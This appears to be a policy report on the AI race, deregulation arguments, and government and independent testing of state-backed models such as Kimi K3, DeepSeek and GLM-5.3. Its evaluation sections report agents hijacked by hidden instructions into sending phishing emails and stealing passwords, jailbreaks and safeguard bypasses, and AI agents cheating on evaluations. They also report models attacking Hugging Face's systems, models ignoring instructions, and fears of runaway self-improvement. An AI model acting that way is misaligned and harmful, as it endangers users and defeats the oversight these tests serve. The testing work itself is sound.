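OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless competitor limits, but does not prevent, a fall in standards. Suppose one company removes most of its safeguards. A second could lower its own to just above that level, and a third to just above the second. The second and third would both be keeping a promise like OpenAI's, yet all three companies would be much less safe than before. Public announcements would at least let governments see this happening, which is a good reason for Google DeepMind to promise them too.

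### Abiri's case against deregulating to win

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, of Peking University's School of Transnational Law, challenges the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri examines three assumptions and asks whether deregulation would help a country win the race, without disputing that there is one.

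The first claim is that moving faster creates a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last, because competitors can copy methods, steal software or learn from published models. He cites figures showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. A country that abolishes a safety rule to gain a few months' lead may still face the danger long after losing that lead.

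The second assumption is that rules slow innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and that stricter environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. He cites a review by the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology.

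The third assumption is that faster development makes a country more secure. Abiri considers this over three periods. In the near term, weak rules help hostile governments and criminals use AI for cyberattacks and disinformation. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons. In the long term, competing countries might deploy systems that none of them can control. If each country deregulates because it fears the other, both become less safe.

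The first argument is weaker than it looks. The figures come from a leaderboard on which people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and models with similar scores can differ widely in dangerous abilities, as Kimi K3 and the leading closed models do in cyberattack skills. Rapid copying can also support the opposite conclusion, because if competitors are only months behind, a country that slows down for a year might lose its lead entirely.

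The second argument works well for ordinary regulation. The Commission's own estimate suggests that postponing Europe's high-risk duties will save businesses fairly little. But the evidence from carmakers is less relevant to a rule that makes a frontier developer wait, because delay is the purpose of such a rule. Some precautions also make models worse, as the Apertus team found when it removed data with restrictive licences.

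The third argument is the strongest and does not depend on the other two. Even if speed gave the United States a lasting lead, Americans would still suffer if criminals misused an American model or its developer lost control of it. Chinese competition is a reason to protect model weights from theft and to fund research, but a poor reason to skip tests that would reveal whether American models are dangerous.

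### The case for keeping pace

People can argue for keeping pace without arguing for deregulation. Amodei, whose company has supported AI safety laws, thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. His main reason, given in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also expects great benefits from AI and believes that developers can make it safe.

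If China gained a decisive advantage first, it might use that advantage to threaten other countries or spy on their citizens, and American safety rules would no longer make much difference. On this view, a careful developer also does more good near the front, where it can influence industry practice, than far behind. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which Anthropic practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually become more interested in those practices.

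Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a Chinese lead is poorly explained. Advocates rarely say which abilities matter, how large a lead would be decisive or how it would become military power. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and skilled workers also affect which country is stronger. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it is unclear why the country that built it would still control it.

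Keeping pace with China does not require going as fast as possible. A country with a six-month lead can spend two months on safety tests and stay ahead. Agreeing on the size of the lead is harder, because companies and officials who want to move quickly have a reason to underestimate it. Chinese state investment matters here mainly if it shortens the lead. So far, American chip controls have offset much of its effect by raising the price DeepSeek pays for processors.

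### Amodei's proposals for a slower race

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposes a three-step plan for slowing AI development while staying ahead of China. Frontier companies would first admit independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

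Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about speed. First, AI had begun to do much more of the work of building the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could become too fast for developers to control. Second, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face's systems. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

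The November essay turned this plan into five principles for American law:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government could block training that was too dangerous.

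The last two principles address the main gap in the White House Accord, its lack of a limit on speed. They would also solve a problem that the companies cannot solve alone, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree with each other. Amodei notes that some agreements to slow down would be legally difficult without government support.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow parts of the plan. It let in outside evaluators, delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. The 14-day wait is at most a quarter of the one Amodei wants the law to require. The shorter wait fits his claim that competition limits what a company can do alone, but it also makes Anthropic's example less impressive. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone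 dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Critics see a commercial motive in the November plan. *Axios* reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules that protect its position. Anthropic could benefit if smaller competitors struggled to pay for evaluators and audits. But a limit on using the strongest models to build their successors would fall mainly on leading companies, including Anthropic, so it is harder to dismiss as self-interest than the evaluation and audit requirements are.

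Chinese competition is the more serious difficulty, because an American law would not make DeepSeek or Moonshot wait. If American developers produced two much stronger models a year, the waits would take up four to six months of that year, although people and older models could continue the research during them. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips so that Chinese developers cannot use that time to catch up, and also to seek an agreement with China. His plan therefore depends on an American lead that Beijing is spending public money to erase. If Beijing succeeded, American companies would have a much stronger argument for ending the waits.

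## Government tests and signed commitments: how state-backed developers compare

A leading developer could cite a careless foreign competitor as a reason to weaken its own safeguards, so it matters how capable and well safeguarded state-backed models are. Developers have a commercial interest in the answer, but several governments now test foreign models themselves, and 20 developers have signed a common set of safety commitments that outsiders can check.

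### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot, whose investors include Chinese state funds, opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model between those dates and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

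One test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model must build the strongest attack it can. Its score depends on how many of 16 capabilities it achieves, from reaching the faulty code to running an attacker's code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. But it never managed to run an attacker's code on the target, which the best closed models did on about half the tasks.

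The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got about halfway on average, further than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11, but well short of the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

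The network was also easier to attack than most real ones. It had no defenders, models were not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

Kimi K3 attempted all of this despite its safeguards. The closed models ran without their system safeguards, so their scores do not reflect what an ordinary user could get them to do. As Woodward and Rogoyski note, Moonshot warns in its release notes that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when its instructions are ambiguous.

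Moonshot released the weights after the assessment, as TechInformed reports. Neither institute had any power to delay this.

### American tests of DeepSeek

CAISI had already tested DeepSeek's models, with worse results for security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three of them with four American models. In one set of tests, the evaluators tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material the agents were working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or stole users' passwords. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests,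 compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The evaluation had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to assess Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That is reason for caution about which findings officials chose to emphasise, but political framing alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 94 to 8.

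State ownership cannot explain the gap either, because DeepSeek had no known state investors until June 2026.

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. To combine results from different tests, CAISI treated models like students sitting an exam. The chance that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI estimated both from many models' results on many tasks, then converted capability to a scale on which each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

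The size of the gap varied greatly between tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Expert-level science (FrontierScience) | 74% | 79% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Cybersecurity puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

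The questions in PortBench and this version of ARC-AGI-2 are not public, so developers cannot easily prepare for them. DeepSeek's own reported results, mostly on better-known tests, had put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly. South Korea's ministry faced a similar problem when contestants accused Motif of training for a public index, and unpublished questions are the obvious remedy.

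CAISI's 2026 evaluation covered capability and cost but not safeguards. It therefore leaves open whether DeepSeek had fixed the weaknesses of the year before.

### Z.ai's models

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, is the clearest example of a state-backed developer whose AI is close to the most advanced. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and investment funds belonging to several Chinese cities bought shares before it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

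CAISI left the American models' public safeguards on when it tested security and refusals for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026. GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek's earlier models. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried against it succeeded. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak.

But when the evaluators gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Chinese developers evidently differ, and a model with good safeguards in one area can have poor ones in another.

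The comparison disadvantaged Z.ai in one way, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, without any extra filters from Z.ai's online service, while the American models had theirs. This is still the right test for a model that anyone can download, and CAISI points out that it understates the danger, since users can remove the model's safeguards.

Z.ai announced a much stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. There is no known order requiring the state-backed developer to delay the release.

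Two weeks were not enough. In Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, staff at Anthropic describe getting round the safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the test. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own guarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if buyers distrust it, but other testers also found the model unusually capable:

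- CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September.
- Irregular, a private security company, found that it completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
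- Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code.

GLM-5.3 weakens two conclusions that seemed sound in July. Withdrawing a closed American model now protects less, because attackers can download a model closer to it in capability. GLM-5.3 also gives leading developers a better excuse than Kimi K3 did to invoke their clauses about careless competitors. The excuse is still incomplete, because GLM-5.3 trails the leading closed models. None of those developers appears to have used it.

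### Chinese tests of Chinese models

Chinese organisations test these models too, though mostly outside the government's approval process. In February 2026 the state-funded Shanghai AI Laboratory updated the risk assessments it had begun the previous July, with harder tests for cyberattacks, deception, manipulation and self-copying. In late 2025 Concordia AI, which helped write the laboratory's framework, launched a public monitoring service that applies the same tests to Chinese and foreign models, so Chinese readers can compare DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's without relying on the American government.

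DeepSeek published some of its own safety results in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, the same month as CAISI's critical evaluation. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said its online service was safer because it had an additional filter. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks made the model much less safe. Downloaded copies of R1 come without DeepSeek's filter, which partly explains the apparent conflict between the two accounts.

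The Chinese government does not appear to have published any test of dangerous capabilities in Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Officials may have tested them privately, but a foreign buyer has no way of knowing.

### Who kept the Seoul promise

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out how the company would assess severe risks and at what threshold it would refuse to develop or release a model.

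METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of these frameworks. By December 2025 it included frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. Some of the others had published more general accounts of how they manage AI risks.

| Connection with state money | On METR's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| State ownership, investment or direct support for the company's AI | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (Z.ai) |
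| A minority stake held by a Gulf state fund | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | None |
| Little or no known state money for the company's AI models | Amazon, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung |

The first group includes Z.ai, the two Emirati developers, Mistral and Cohere. France's public investment bank owns shares in Mistral, and in December 2024 Canada's government promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power. Naver is also in the group because of South Korea's contest for national models, but the contest's funding cannot have prompted Naver's framework, which was published in June 2024, more than a year before the contest began.

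On this count, three of the six state-backed companies published a framework, compared with nine of the other 14. But if Gulf investments also count as state backing, the figures become six of nine and six of 11, a higher share for the state-backed companies. Because the difference reverses with the definition, it doesn't show that state money makes companies less likely to publish a framework.

Nationality is a better predictor of whether a signatory is on METR's list. Nine of the 11 American signatories are on it, but only three of the nine others are. Those nine include three Chinese companies, none of which is listed. American companies build most of the leading models, so they face more questions about severe risks. A developer of small models, such as the Technology Innovation Institute, has less to put in a framework, although the institute did promise one.

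Nearly all the frameworks were weak, so those from state-backed companies were not obviously worse. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most companies set no numerical limit on the risk they would accept, and most did not say which capabilities would make them pause development. G42's promise to pause if it cannot secure a model is therefore stronger than many private companies' promises.

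Publishing a framework is also easier than following one, as the records of three private American companies suggest. xAI had published only a draft by the Paris deadline. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training, which is hard to reconcile with the commitment not to develop a model whose risks it could not control.

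Broader ratings show a similar pattern. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, gave Z.ai a D for its overall approach to safety, the same grade as DeepSeek, xAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, C+.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which are among the most important state-backed developers, never signed the Seoul commitments. But DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed separate commitments in December 2024 through China's AI Industry Alliance, which has close links to the government. These cover safety testing, data security and openness about how models work. They resemble the Seoul commitments in many ways but do not require a company to publish thresholds at which it would stop. Without published thresholds, outsiders cannot tell what test result would have made Z.ai keep GLM-5.3's weights private.

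### The network of government testers

Government institutes began to coordinate their tests in November 2024, when the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

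The members have run several joint exercises. In one, published in June 2025, they tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, then had both people and an AI model judge the answers.

The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm, so a good result in English did not guarantee one in Telugu. The AI judge's reliability also varied, which matters for countries such as India and Switzerland, whose national models cover languages with few human testers. A government that relied on automatic grading might approve a model whose faults the grader had missed.

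A later exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The aim was to agree on how to run such tests, since results can depend on choices such as how many attempts an agent gets. Shared methods are a modest common standard, but without them a developer could keep trying tests until one made its model seem safe. According to NIST, the network has since published a list of key practices and open questions.

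China is not a member. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, state laboratories and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in similar discussions. China has also started a wider organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) explains that President Xi Jinping promised in July 2026 to cooperate with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through it, and that many see it as a rival to American-led efforts.

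Two groups could produce separate sets of tests, making it easier for a developer to pass one and ignore the other. The US–China dialogue set up in September 2026 might provide a way to compare results, but has not yet led to a published joint test.

### What the testers can and cannot do

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, as Kimi K3's one complete attack did. Proving that a model lacks one is much harder, because someone else might get more out of the same model with better instructions, tools or further training. CAISI's staff have also found AI agents cheating on evaluations, for example by looking up published solutions, which can make a model seem more capable than it is.

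Small differences between scores mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later. The gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models was too large to be explained by that sort of variation.

Timing limits what a government can do with test results. The Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before the planned release of the model's weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out about three weeks after Z.ai had released that model's weights, when nobody could recall them. UK AISI makes the same point about open models in general. Defenders can still use the findings to repair their systems, which is the main practical benefit of testing an open-weight model after release.

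Most institutes in the network can only advise. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models or order them to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. The American order of June 2026 relied on export law, which the Commerce Department could not have used against Moonshot. Only the Chinese government could have stopped Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3's weights.

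### What public money adds to testing

Irregular and Anthropic both found faults in GLM-5.3 without public money. Public funding matters more when a comparison needs closed models with their safeguards switched off. Developers are unlikely to give these to a competitor, but several have given them to government testers under voluntary agreements. A public institute also has no model to sell, although its government may have companies to promote.

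The safety institutes' budgets are small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Japan is giving Noetra about 240 times the American centre's annual budget in a single year to build a model. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, roughly a fifth of what it promised Cohere.

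The American centre is also unstable. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians soften or suppress findings, while supporters hope it will bring the centre more influence and money.

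The centre published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September and has since issued guidance on handling incidents during training and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. The Associated Press's report in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore too sweeping. But the evaluations the centre has published under its newer names have all focused on Chinese models, with American ones as the comparison. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments.

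A foreign ministry choosing between Kimi and Claude can therefore read an American government report on Kimi's weaknesses, but no equivalent report on Claude. It could turn to Britain's institute, which also publishes results for American models, or pay for its own tests, as Japan did with GLM-5.3. The ministry has a stronger reason to fund testing than to fund another model, because test results would help it judge every supplier, including the domestic developers it funds.
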